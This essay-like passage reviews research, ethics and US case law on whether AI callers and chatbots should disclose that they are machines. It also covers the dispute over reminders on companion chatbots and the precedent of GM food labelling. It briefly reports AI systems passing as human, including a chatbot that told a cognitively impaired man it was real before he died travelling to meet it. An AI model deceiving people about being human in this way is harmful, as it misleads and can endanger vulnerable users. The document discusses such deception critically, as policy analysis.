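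None of this applies to a pure question of value, such as whether it is acceptable to let someone think they are talking to a person when no harm results. To use the theorem, we need an answer that is correct whatever the voters think, and a way to estimate how often they find it. Some philosophers believe that moral questions have such answers, but nobody can score people's past moral judgments the way they would score forecasts. We therefore can't tell whether the average voter is right 55% or 45% of the time, so a large majority could equally be a sign of truth or of error. A vote or survey can still establish what people want. If 80% of receptionists say they would like a notice, that is good evidence that most of them would, even if all of them are wrong about how often the machines make mistakes.

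## What happens when people are told they are dealing with a machine

Telling people that a caller or chatbot is a machine can have three effects, which people often confuse. It can correct a mistaken belief, as when a receptionist learns that a caller is software. It can change how someone values the same service, as when a patient finds identical advice colder after learning that an AI wrote it. It can also change what people do, such as whether they hang up or buy. Disclosure can correct a mistaken belief without changing how people value the service or what they do.

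The kind of notice matters too. A first notice comes at the start of a call or chat, a reminder repeats it during use, and a content label marks published text, pictures or video. Researchers have tested many content labels and far fewer first notices. There seems to be no published trial of reminders that a companion chatbot isn't human.

### Who already knows

A label can correct only people who have mistaken a chatbot for a human. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Afterwards, 98–99% said they had been talking to an AI, whether or not they had seen a label. Of those who had seen no label, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one.

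People are much worse at recognizing AI writing from a single piece of text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed Americans an AI-written message without naming its author. Of these readers, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

Neither experiment used speech, and people in an online study may suspect software sooner than a busy receptionist would. The people who answered Google's recorded Duplex calls in 2018 seemed not to realize they were talking to software, although Google chose which recordings to release. Most chatbot users therefore probably learn nothing new from an opening notice, but many people on the phone may.

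### Purchases and cooperation

*Machines vs. Humans* (2019), a field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that disclosure reduces sales. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchases by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and empathetic, although its abilities hadn't changed. The drop was smaller when disclosure came later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before.

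That is a huge effect, but it may not apply to a call like Duplex's. The people in Luo's experiment hadn't asked for a sales call and lost little by ending it, while a restaurant that hangs up on a booking loses a customer. Google could hardly have kept Duplex running for eight years with an opening notice if the notice had ended four calls in five. The experiment is also seven years old. If experience with AI softens the reaction, as Luo's team found, the effect should be smaller now that far more people have used AI.

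In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, who cited Duplex as a reason for the study, had people repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Some played a person and some a bot, and the researchers either told them the truth about which it was or lied, so that they could separate the effect of the bot's play from the effect of its label. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but telling players the truth eliminated this advantage. Players who knew they faced a bot didn't become more willing to cooperate with it over time, however cooperative it was.

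A 2025 experiment, *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, tested a milder kind of disclosure. Players received a message from another player, and the researchers measured how much they then trusted the sender. Some knew that the sender had used AI to write the message, some knew that the sender had written it alone, and some didn't know which. Trust didn't differ detectably between the three groups. For self-reported trust, the data were 37 times more likely if disclosure made no difference than if it made one. For the objective measure, they were only four times more likely, so a modest effect on behaviour remains possible. The sender was always a person, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about bots.

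Recent evidence on sales comes mostly from labels on advertising. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes an analysis of eight studies, some with data from Meta, in which labelling an advert as AI-made cut the click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points. That would be most of the clicks on an advert that 3% of viewers click, but about a ninth of them if 20% do. People took the label as a sign of low effort and assumed the product was poor too. The drop was larger for handmade goods and smaller when the advert emphasised the efficiency of machines. Prolific, which recruits research participants, summarises a study by Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) in which AI labels reduced engagement on social media because viewers felt less connected to creators who seemed to have made less effort. Signs of greater effort reduced the loss.

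### Trust and perceived quality

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people on how disclosing AI use at work affects trust. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that trust fell every time. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she had graded with AI, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when people were told that the AI had only proofread or that a person had checked its work, and familiarity with AI didn't prevent the drop. Trust fell most when a third party revealed AI use that someone hadn't disclosed.

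In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that disclosing AI use may still be the better policy. That depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose disclosure lowers an audience's trust by 18% and exposure lowers it by 30% (the 30% is invented for illustration). Someone who cares only about trust would then do better to hide their AI use whenever the chance of exposure is below 60% (18 ÷ 30). A voluntary disclosure rule would therefore penalise honest people unless exposure was quite likely.

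Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examines why trust falls. Schilke and Reimann had 94 people imagine working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT rated their trust at 2.38 on average, compared with 2.81 for the others. The difference is 0.46 standard deviations, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87. Participants who learned about ChatGPT also saw the director's methods as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first see the AI use as unusual, which then leads to the other doubts. If so, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes routine. The experiment can't establish that order, because participants gave all the ratings after reading the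 same letter. People also particularly expect personal attention when someone is being dismissed.

These experiments are about trust in a *person* who used a machine. They matter for rules on labelling an artist's or a professor's work, but they are less relevant to automated calls, because telling a salon that a call is automated doesn't tell it how hard anyone worked.

Labels can also lower ratings of the work itself. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people read medical advice with different author labels. They rated advice with an AI label as less empathic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and less reliable (by 0.28) than advice with a human label. Saying that a human and an AI had produced it together didn't help. *The authenticity penalty* describes 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. In 14 of them,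 believing that an AI was involved significantly lowered people's ratings.

News readers seem less bothered. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), readers trusted an article about as much with a one-line notice of AI use as with no notice. A detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles, from 9.94 to 9.18 on the study's scale, but not in political ones. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review, found only ten studies of disclosure in journalism. Several of those also varied the supposed author, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the notice.

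The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), which pools 440 results from 76,142 people on how consumers respond to AI. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to a human. The gap was 0.53 when people learned that the AI performed worse than the human. It was still 0.23 when the two performed equally well, which looks like a preference for a human source rather than a judgment of quality. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a strong dislike of AI to a clear preference for it.

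The gap also seems to be closing. It averaged 0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in those from 2020 on. The latest study appeared in 2023, before today's models. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it, and that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. They may be right, but it is too early to assume that the penalty disappears outside the laboratory. Only 21 of the 440 results came from field settings, and those averaged 0.25 with a wide margin of error.

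### Persuasion

The evidence suggests that AI labels don't make written arguments less persuasive, although people sometimes want labels because they expect them to weaken propaganda. Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told a random third that an expert AI had written it, told another third that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

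The label is therefore unlikely to have reduced the messages' effect by more than about 18%. Of those who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so its limited effect can't be because readers ignored it. Without the label, 69% wouldn't have thought an AI was the author. If the label worked only on that group, the largest plausible reduction among them would be about 2.5 points, or a quarter of the messages' effect. The label thus corrected many people's beliefs about the author but hardly changed their views of the policy.

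This finding has limits. Gallegos's team chose obscure, uncontroversial policies, corrected the AI's factual errors by hand, and called the author an "expert" AI, which may have made the AI look better. The data are also from 2024. Older people did respond about 3 points less favourably to an AI label than to a human one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment found the same in conversation. The bot moved people's views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent card before the chat and a banner throughout. By itself this is a weak test of whether learning that they are talking to a machine protects people, because only about 2% of the unlabelled group were mistaken about that. Even if a label had made all of them immune, the average shift would have fallen by only about a quarter of a point. The two experiments are more convincing together, because labels did not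 reduce persuasion either where many people would otherwise have been unaware of the machine or where almost everyone already knew.

When the chatbot's card also revealed which side it would argue for and quoted its instructions to conceal that goal, the shift dropped to 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may wear off as people get used to such notices. They also required everyone to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so the experiment couldn't show how many people would have left the conversation.

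Pictures are different from written arguments. In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and people's stated willingness to share them by 0.15 and 0.11. A likely reason is that a photograph is evidence that something happened, and readers lose that evidence when they learn that an AI made it, whereas a good argument about college athletes is just as good whoever wrote it. Results for visual media vary, though. *From AI labels to trust* found that labels made AI videos seem less authentic but didn't directly affect trust or people's intention to share them.

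*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they carried an AI label. That experiment measured people's opinions of the arguments, whereas Gallegos's team measured whether people changed their minds. People can call a message unconvincing and still move towards its conclusion, so the lower ratings don't necessarily mean that labels reduce an argument's effect.

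### Emotional support

People value a comforting message partly for its source. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) studied this in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which appears to summarise the same work, people generally found AI replies more supportive than human ones, but felt less heard when they believed that an AI had replied. When the replies were accurately labelled, people felt equally heard by both, so the better quality of the AI replies roughly offset the effect of the label.

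Rubin, Li and colleagues, in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, have since confirmed the penalty in nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants found them more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people still tend to choose a human when they can. It also describes an experiment in which readers rated supposedly human replies as less empathic the more they suspected that an AI had edited them. Without reliable labels, people may therefore also value a friend's sincere message less, because they suspect that an AI helped write it.

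Disclosure may lower ratings without reducing how much people benefit. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites a study by Ho and colleagues in which people opened up about their feelings to a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. They benefited about equally in both cases. Trained humans wrote both sets of replies, so the study isolates the effect of the belief but doesn't show how well a real chatbot would do.

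The way a bot is introduced can also change how people behave without changing what they believe it is. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two identical bots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They wrote longer answers to Sam and found Sam more comforting, although most suspected that both were bots. They also rated D12 slightly friendlier. With so few people, the finding needs repeating, but it suggests that a company could satisfy a disclosure rule in its small print and still get much of the effect of a human persona.

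### Which results apply to an opening notice

Much of this evidence says little about a notice at the start of a call or chat:

| Evidence | What people learned, and how | Bearing on a first notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues | That the caller was a bot, at the start of a sales call | Direct, but only for unwanted calls in 2019 |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | What kind of partner they had in a game | Close, though the players didn't converse |
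| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | That the chatbot was an AI, from a card and a banner | Direct where people already know |
| Dolan | A name and a description of the partner | Direct, but with 22 people |
| Rubin and colleagues | Who had supposedly written a supportive reply | Partial, because people judged written replies |
| Schilke and Reimann | That a person had used AI for a task | Slight, because people were judging the person |
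| Gallegos and colleagues | Who had supposedly written an argument | Slight, because nobody was interacting |

Luo's 2019 experiment is therefore the only strong evidence here on how many sales are lost when a commercial phone call opens with a notice. A regulator shouldn't estimate that loss from figures about adverts or short stories. The loss will probably be largest where many people would otherwise mistake the machine for a person, since a notice changes little for those who already know. Some of the sales in Luo's experiment seem to have depended on customers thinking the caller was a person, and whether a company is entitled to count those as a loss is an ethical question.

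### The dispute over reminders

Some US states now require companion chatbots to remind users repeatedly that they aren't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against relying on these reminders in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. According to *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (UW-Milwaukee and Higley, 2026), they argue that people attached to chatbots already know they are talking to a machine and became attached anyway, so a reminder doesn't correct a misunderstanding. People confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer, so a reminder could even strengthen the attachment. Someone who feels that the chatbot is all they have may also feel lonelier after each reminder. At worst, the researchers fear, a reminder could feed suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own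 reality.

Theirs is an opinion paper, and it doesn't report a trial of reminders. It draws on several kinds of existing evidence:

- studies of people with close ties to chatbots, which support the claim that they know and get attached anyway
- decades of research on how sharing intimate details strengthens attachment
- recent research on a "bittersweet" feeling, in which users take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human
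- news reports about young people who died by suicide, one of whom had written in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot

The US research institute Data & Society spent more than a year talking to chatbot users, therapists and developers. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports that these participants generally weren't confused about what chatbots are. But not every user understands this. *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* (Luria, 2025) describes a cognitively impaired man who fell and died on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real. People who take part in interviews about their chatbots are probably less likely to be mistaken than he was.

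The claim that reminders would increase confiding is weaker, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason to trust its discretion. The limited experimental evidence suggests that a reminder might reduce confiding if it made the bot seem less human. The people in Dolan's report wrote more to the bot with a human identity, and *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites experiments in which people were more willing to share personal information with a humanlike chatbot.

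The claim about sadness doesn't have this problem, because a reminder of something a person already knows can still be painful. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of how AI companions can harm their users, one participant felt "really sad" about venting to an AI about personal difficulties because "it feels like I have no one else". That shows the feeling is real, but not that a notice would make it worse, or for how long. There is even less evidence on suicide. A few deaths can justify caution in designing reminders, but they can't show how often a reminder would cause harm or prevent it.

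Data & Society still recommends regular reminders, but wants them to describe the system's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. It expects little from telling people that a chatbot isn't human, and agrees with Laestadius and Campos-Castillo that this isn't the best way to protect them. An opinion article in Undark (2025) called for frequent reminders both that the user is talking to an AI and that the AI has clear limits.

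The clearest disagreement is over timing. Data & Society wants these disclosures during emotionally heavy exchanges, and *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, also suggests reminders at such moments. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most likely to hurt in those conversations, and they want researchers to find out when to send reminders and when to pause them. Data & Society's interviews can't settle this, because how people use chatbots doesn't show how they would react to an interruption.

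Data & Society has the better case on the content of the notices. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot lost influence only when the notice told people something they didn't know. Many companion users may not know, for example, that their conversations lack the legal confidentiality of therapy, which is one of Campos-Castillo's own concerns. Telling them this might make them more careful about what they share. This is a guess based on an experiment about politics, and upset people may respond to a notice less calmly than people discussing policy.

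The banner in the same experiment is the closest thing to a trial of reminders. It stayed on screen throughout the chat and didn't make people feel noticeably colder towards the bot. But the participants were new to the chatbot and exchanged only a few messages with it about policy, so we can infer almost nothing from the result about how reminders would affect someone who has talked to the same companion chatbot every night for a year.

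A company with a companion chatbot could run the trial itself. It could randomly assign consenting adults to one of four groups: no reminders, reminders that the chatbot isn't human, reminders about its limits, or reminders about its limits that pause during emotional exchanges. After some weeks, it would compare the groups' loneliness, dependence and time spent with other people. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the trial would need about 390 people in each group, or just under 1,600 in all. Detecting the gravest risks would require a far larger trial. If one user in 1,000 had a suicidal crisis during the study and reminders doubled that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people per group to have the same chance of detecting the increase.

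## Whether wanting to know justifies a duty to tell

Some people would want automated callers to say they are automated even if a trial showed that this prevented no fraud or mistakes. Their wish doesn't create a duty by itself. A salon owner might also want to know a caller's religion, and callers have no duty to reveal that. But a booking program, unlike a human caller, has no private life to protect, so the objection to telling is mostly that the company would lose bookings. (There are exceptions, such as someone with a speech impairment who uses an AI voice to make calls and would rather not explain why.) A fairly modest reason for telling could therefore be enough to create a duty.

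### Reasons that don't depend on harm

One argument for a duty to tell is that people have a claim not to be deceived. On this view, it is wrong to give someone a false belief for your own ends without their consent, and a lifelike AI voice used without notice will predictably lead people to believe a human is calling. Anthropic applies a similar principle to its Claude models. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a paper on correcting a model's behaviour while it runs, reproduces the company's definition of deception as trying to create false beliefs that people "haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening".

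Software that says nothing false can still mislead people by staying silent, if the company behind it has helped to create the misunderstanding. A company that gives its software a voice people can't tell from a person's knows they will think a person is speaking. The company could reply that human callers don't announce that they are human, and that even Anthropic's principle lets Claude keep its opinions to itself, but in those cases the speaker hasn't helped to create a misunderstanding. If the company used a plainly robotic voice, this argument wouldn't require a notice.

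Slaw's *Do You Need to Know You Are Speaking With a Robot?* (2018), a legal column from the week of the Duplex demonstration, asks whether a business could reasonably refuse to sell to a machine's owner and, if not, why it needs to know it is speaking with a machine. One answer is that the business could use the information in other ways, such as deciding to read a date back. Another is that a false belief can wrong someone even if it doesn't change what they do. Macquarie University's *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* imagines that a friend gives a heartfelt eulogy at your mother's funeral and you later discover that an AI wrote it. You would have sat through the same service either way, but you might still feel wronged.

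The seriousness of the deception depends partly on what it hides. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on consent and social robots, describes the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between robots that mislead people about the world and robots that mislead them about themselves. Danaher thinks it is less serious for a robot to fake an ability it lacks than to hide one it has. An "um" on the phone fakes human hesitation, which seems fairly trivial. But if the software also compares the receptionist's answers with those of every other salon in town, the human voice hides something the receptionist would want to know.

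A different reason for disclosure is that people need to know what kind of relationship they are in to consent to it. Practical Ethics' *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (2024), an Oxford prize essay, compares the user of an undisclosed chatbot with someone who means to go to Oxford and boards the Cambridge train by mistake. Nobody forced them, but a false belief led them to do something they didn't intend. The essay also draws a comparison with medicine, where doctors must tell patients what patients can't be expected to find out for themselves. Technology companies have a similar advantage in knowledge over their users.

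The train comparison works only if it matters to the person's purpose that the other party is human. It doesn't apply to a receptionist who wants to fill the three o'clock appointment, because a human or an AI caller can fill it. It does apply to a widower who joins an online group to meet other bereaved people, if software writes the replies. Consent is therefore a strong reason for a notice where people are looking for human company, but a weak one for bookings.

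*Knowledge Isn't Power* also points out that a robot can reduce people's autonomy while they feel fully in control, so knowing that it is a robot may not be enough for informed consent. But that is a reason to tell people more, while still telling them that it is a robot.

People may also want to control what they put into a conversation. The blog post *We deserve to know if something was generated by AI* complains that customers put more effort into their messages when they think a support agent is human. On this argument, people are entitled to decide how much patience or personal detail to give software, which they can't do unless they know they're talking to it. A notice about recording may serve privacy better, but it wouldn't tell customers that no person will read what they write. The wasted effort is small in one chat, but a large company can impose it on millions of people.

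Finally, people need to know whom to hold responsible. If a caller promises to pay for any missed appointment, the salon has to know who will keep that promise. But the company can be responsible whether a person or a program made the call, and according to Slaw, there is little difficulty in enforcing a contract that software has made. *Truth in bots* (Seth's Blog, 2019) adds that a human agent may have no power to change anything and no incentive to care, and suggests that customers would like to know that too. So the need to hold someone responsible mostly supports a different notice, one that names the business and states what the caller can decide. Knowing that the caller is software still helps if you are about to explain your circumstances and ask for an exception.

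### When a service works better because people are mistaken

Disclosure eliminated most of the company's sales in Luo's experiment, and supportive messages comfort people less when they think an AI wrote them. It isn't obvious that these losses should count against disclosure.

If only welfare matters, a benefit counts even if it came from a false belief, such as the comfort someone gets from a machine they mistake for a nurse. Sales are less clearly a benefit, because a customer who would have refused to deal with a machine may have bought something useful or something they didn't need, and the sales figures don't show which.

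A welfare calculation also has to include what happens when people find out. Suppose a helpline's callers each gain 10 points of well-being if they think they are talking to a person and 7 if they know it is software, so saying nothing gains 3 points per caller. If each caller who later finds out loses 20 points, silence does more harm than good once more than 15% of callers find out (3 ÷ 20). These numbers are invented, and they leave out the people who become suspicious of real nurses. According to *Constitutional adapters*, Anthropic wants Claude to be honest partly because it talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in later ones.

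On a different view, which is based on respect for persons and owes most to Immanuel Kant, a company that relies on a customer's mistake gets their cooperation by bypassing their judgment. The customer can't agree to this, because agreeing would require knowing what the company is hiding. Sales lost through disclosure therefore don't count against it at all, just as a butcher can't object to accurate scales on the ground that rigged ones bring in more money.

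This is harder to accept when the mistaken person is the one who benefits. If someone in danger will hang up on software and no human is free to answer, few people would insist that the software identify itself in its first sentence. Anthropic's definition suggests a way to handle such cases, because it depends on what people would consent to if they understood what was happening. Most of us would accept being misled about a surprise party. A helpline could ask its users in advance whether they would rather not be told when software is answering, and tell everyone who doesn't say yes. Many people who care only about welfare could accept this too, since on one common view, what is good for you is what you would want if you were well informed.

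A company's gains from users mistaking a machine for a person should count for nothing, and users' gains should count only if users would accept being misled to get them. Someone who asks whether they are talking to a machine has shown that they don't accept being misled. This is a moral argument for the truthful answer that Gausen and colleagues want models to give.

When users already know that a chatbot isn't human, however, their comfort doesn't depend on a mistake, just as a reader can cry over a novel without thinking it is true. Since these users aren't deceived, a duty to keep reminding them has to rest on evidence that reminders do some good, and that evidence is still missing.

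But users who know that a companion chatbot is software may still mistakenly believe that it misses them between conversations. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) sorts systems into four levels by how far they claim humanlikeness, agency and selfhood. Because people don't read user agreements closely, it proposes getting explicit consent at every level through a dialogue that presents example scenarios. It also describes the problem of a "Santa Claus AI", where an adult has to decide when and how to tell a child that the system isn't a person. A consent dialogue might suit a companion that someone will talk to for a year, but it would be excessive before a booking call.

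### The dispute over genetically modified food

Food labelling is the closest precedent for a disclosure rule that specialists think unnecessary. Scientists widely consider genetically modified (GM) food safe, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science opposed compulsory labels in 2012. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, note that most US consumers have consistently told pollsters they want labels, but that majorities haven't voted for them in ballot initiatives. Voters hear about costs that poll questions usually leave out, which may explain the difference.

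*Labeling GM Foods* (2016), an article from Harvard, describes the main argument against mandatory labels, which is that GM foods are generally safe and labels would lead consumers to believe they aren't. Opponents of AI notices can similarly argue that automated callers are accurate and that a notice would make people think they aren't. But this reasoning works only if safety or accuracy is the sole reason for wanting the label. A shopper may accept that GM corn is safe and still object to how farmers grow it. The article responds to the argument by appealing to democracy and autonomy.

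Cass Sunstein stated the second premise forcefully when he wrote that a compulsory label would "inevitably" lead many consumers to suspect that officials and scientists thought something was wrong with GM food. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk agreed in *Sunstein on GMO Labeling*, and noted that he and Anne Rozan had published nearly the same argument in 2008. According to an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, some groups campaigned for labels because they wanted to stigmatise the food. Some supporters of AI labels probably hope to discourage AI too, but that doesn't weaken other supporters' reasons.

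Sunstein (2017), in *On the Costs and Benefits of Mandatory Labeling*, asks whether a market failure justifies mandatory labels and whether their benefits exceed their costs. The benefits are hard to measure. Agencies have variously declared them impossible to quantify, calculated how large they would need to be to justify the costs, predicted effects such as better health, or asked what people would pay for the information. Each approach has serious problems. For example, people may not know enough to say what the information is worth to them.

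The benefits needed to justify disclosure are easy to calculate for an automated call. Suppose a notice takes four seconds of a receptionist's time at $18 an hour, which costs two cents. If it also makes one more booking in 100 fail, and each failed booking costs the salon and the customer a combined $20, that adds 20 cents per call. The notice is then worthwhile if the people who answer value knowing at 22 cents or more per call. These figures are invented, but real ones would show whether the dispute is over pennies or dollars per call.

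### What happened in Vermont

In July 2016 Vermont became the only US state to put a compulsory GM label into effect. Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018) notes that the requirement lasted 27 days before a federal law replaced it, though the labels stayed on some packages for months. Kolodinsky and Lusk compared attitudes in Vermont with those in the rest of the country, using surveys of 7,871 people. Higher numbers mean more opposition or concern on a scale from 1 to 5:

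| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Across all respondents, opposition in Vermont was 0.63 points higher than in the rest of the country before the labels and 0.34 points higher afterwards, a relative fall of about 0.28. Kolodinsky and Lusk preferred a model that allowed opposition to follow a separate trend in each place, which gave a fall of 0.59. Because opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels appeared, this model compares the later surveys with a continuation of that rise.

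The study's headline result, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from dividing 0.59 by Vermont's predicted score *after* labelling. Dividing by the predicted score without labels gives 16%, and the simpler estimate gives about 7%. None of these figures is the share of opponents who changed their minds.

By March 2017 the difference between Vermont and the rest of the country was almost back to its 2014 level and above its 2015 level. Much of the apparent fall therefore comes from a high reading just before the labels and a low one just after. The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said by phone whether they supported GM ingredients in the food supply, while the national sample said online how worried they were about GM food as a health hazard. Comparing changes over time removes any constant difference between the questions, but it isolates the effect of the labels only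 if answers to both would have moved in parallel without them.

The results are good evidence that a plain label doesn't have to alarm people, but much weaker evidence that labels reassure them for long. Lusk had expected labels to act as warnings, and he deserves credit for publishing a result that contradicted him. But the evidence comes from one state's labeling law, which legislators passed without a ballot campaign, and the label said only that a product was made, or partly made, with genetic engineering. Kolodinsky and Lusk suspect that labels give people a sense of control, but their data can't show why attitudes changed.

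For AI, the study suggests a regulator shouldn't assume a notice will turn people against automated calls in general. The study measured opinions, not purchases, so it can't be used to predict how many people will hang up. People could become more relaxed about a technology that always identifies itself and still decline to buy from it.

### What American courts accept as a reason

US law protects the right not to speak, so courts have had to decide whether consumers' wish to know can justify a compulsory label. The best-known ruling that it cannot is the Second Circuit's *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), which concerned a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The Food and Drug Administration had found the milk safe, and scientists couldn't tell it from other milk.

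Two of the three judges blocked the law. They accepted that Vermonters wanted the information, but held that "consumer curiosity alone" couldn't justify forcing producers to make even an accurate statement. Otherwise, they reasoned, states could require producers to disclose what grain their cows ate or how old they were at slaughter. They added that shoppers who cared could buy from producers who volunteered the information.

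Judge Leval dissented, arguing that the majority had ignored why Vermonters were curious. They were worried about long-term effects on health, the treatment of cows, the survival of small farms and genetic technology. In his view, the producers wanted concealment, which free-speech law has little reason to protect. He also noted that the ruling applied only where a state offered no reason beyond curiosity.

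In *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on labels showing where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meat producers said the labels served only "idle curiosity". The judges found that three things together made the government's interest substantial: Congress had required similar labels since 1890, consumers had shown that they wanted them for food, and the labels could help during an outbreak of disease. They didn't decide whether a lesser interest would be enough. They were also somewhat cautious about a survey in which 71–73% of consumers said they would pay for the information, because answering yes "doesn't cost a nickel".

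The D.C. Circuit relied on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that set a lenient test for notices containing "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what a business offers. Such a notice must reasonably serve the government's purpose and must not be unduly burdensome. *Zauderer* was about preventing deception, but the D.C. Circuit extended its test to other purposes. The circuit court added that when the purpose is to inform people, the government hardly needs evidence that a notice works, because a notice obviously informs. The Supreme Court later refused, in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), to apply the test to a notice requirement that made clinics advertise state-funded services including abortion, partly because abortion is a controversial subject.

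A requirement to state briefly that a sales call is automated seems likely to pass review under *Zauderer*. The statement is factual, concerns the service, and corrects a probable mistake, which was the original purpose of requiring disclosure in that case. A state would be unwise to defend the requirement by saying only that people want to know.

Warnings are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *The Right Not to Speak*, Calvert (2026) argues that the social media warnings that California and other states require are unconstitutional because they force companies to express the government's subjective opinion about the dangers. The same objection could apply to the chatbot notices about mental-health risks and dependence that Data & Society recommends. The notices most likely to give users of companion chatbots new information may therefore be the hardest to defend in court.

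No court seems to have ruled yet on a law that requires a chatbot or caller to say it is an AI. The closest ruling concerns a New York law that makes retailers disclose when an algorithm has set a price using a customer's personal data. Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Survives First Amendment Challenge* reports that Judge Jed Rakoff upheld the law in October 2025 under *Zauderer*. He found the notice factual and uncontroversial, and thought it irrelevant that retailers would rather not give it.

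The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, the court that decided *Amestoy*. The Washington Legal Foundation filed a brief supporting them, which argued that Rakoff had applied the wrong test and that New York hadn't shown any public harm, according to the foundation's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026). In another case, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a trial court to suspend a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. The court refused, and California asked the Ninth Circuit in July 2026 to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Both laws are about how a company made something, so even final rulings wouldn't settle whether it must say who is talking.

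### Where the comparison with food fails

A food label describes a product, while an opening notice identifies the other party to a conversation. The answers someone gives on the phone, the allowances they make and their openness to persuasion all depend on who they think is listening. The *Amestoy* majority relied on the fact that the hormone made no discernible difference to the milk. But for someone who wants companionship, whether the other party is human is part of what they are getting, so a business can't dismiss it as a production method.

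The Second Circuit's alternative to a compulsory label, voluntary labeling, also works badly for calls. Milk drinkers can choose a brand that advertises its cows as untreated, but a receptionist has to pick up the phone before learning anything about the caller. Human callers could say that they are human, but dishonest companies could program their software to say the same.

The comparison with the Vermont milk label fits content labels better. A label on an advert or a video game also describes how a product was made, and it faces the same objection, that the list of details people might want has no limit. The case for a duty is therefore weaker for these labels than for an opening notice, unless the content would mislead people about something that matters, as a realistic fake photograph does.

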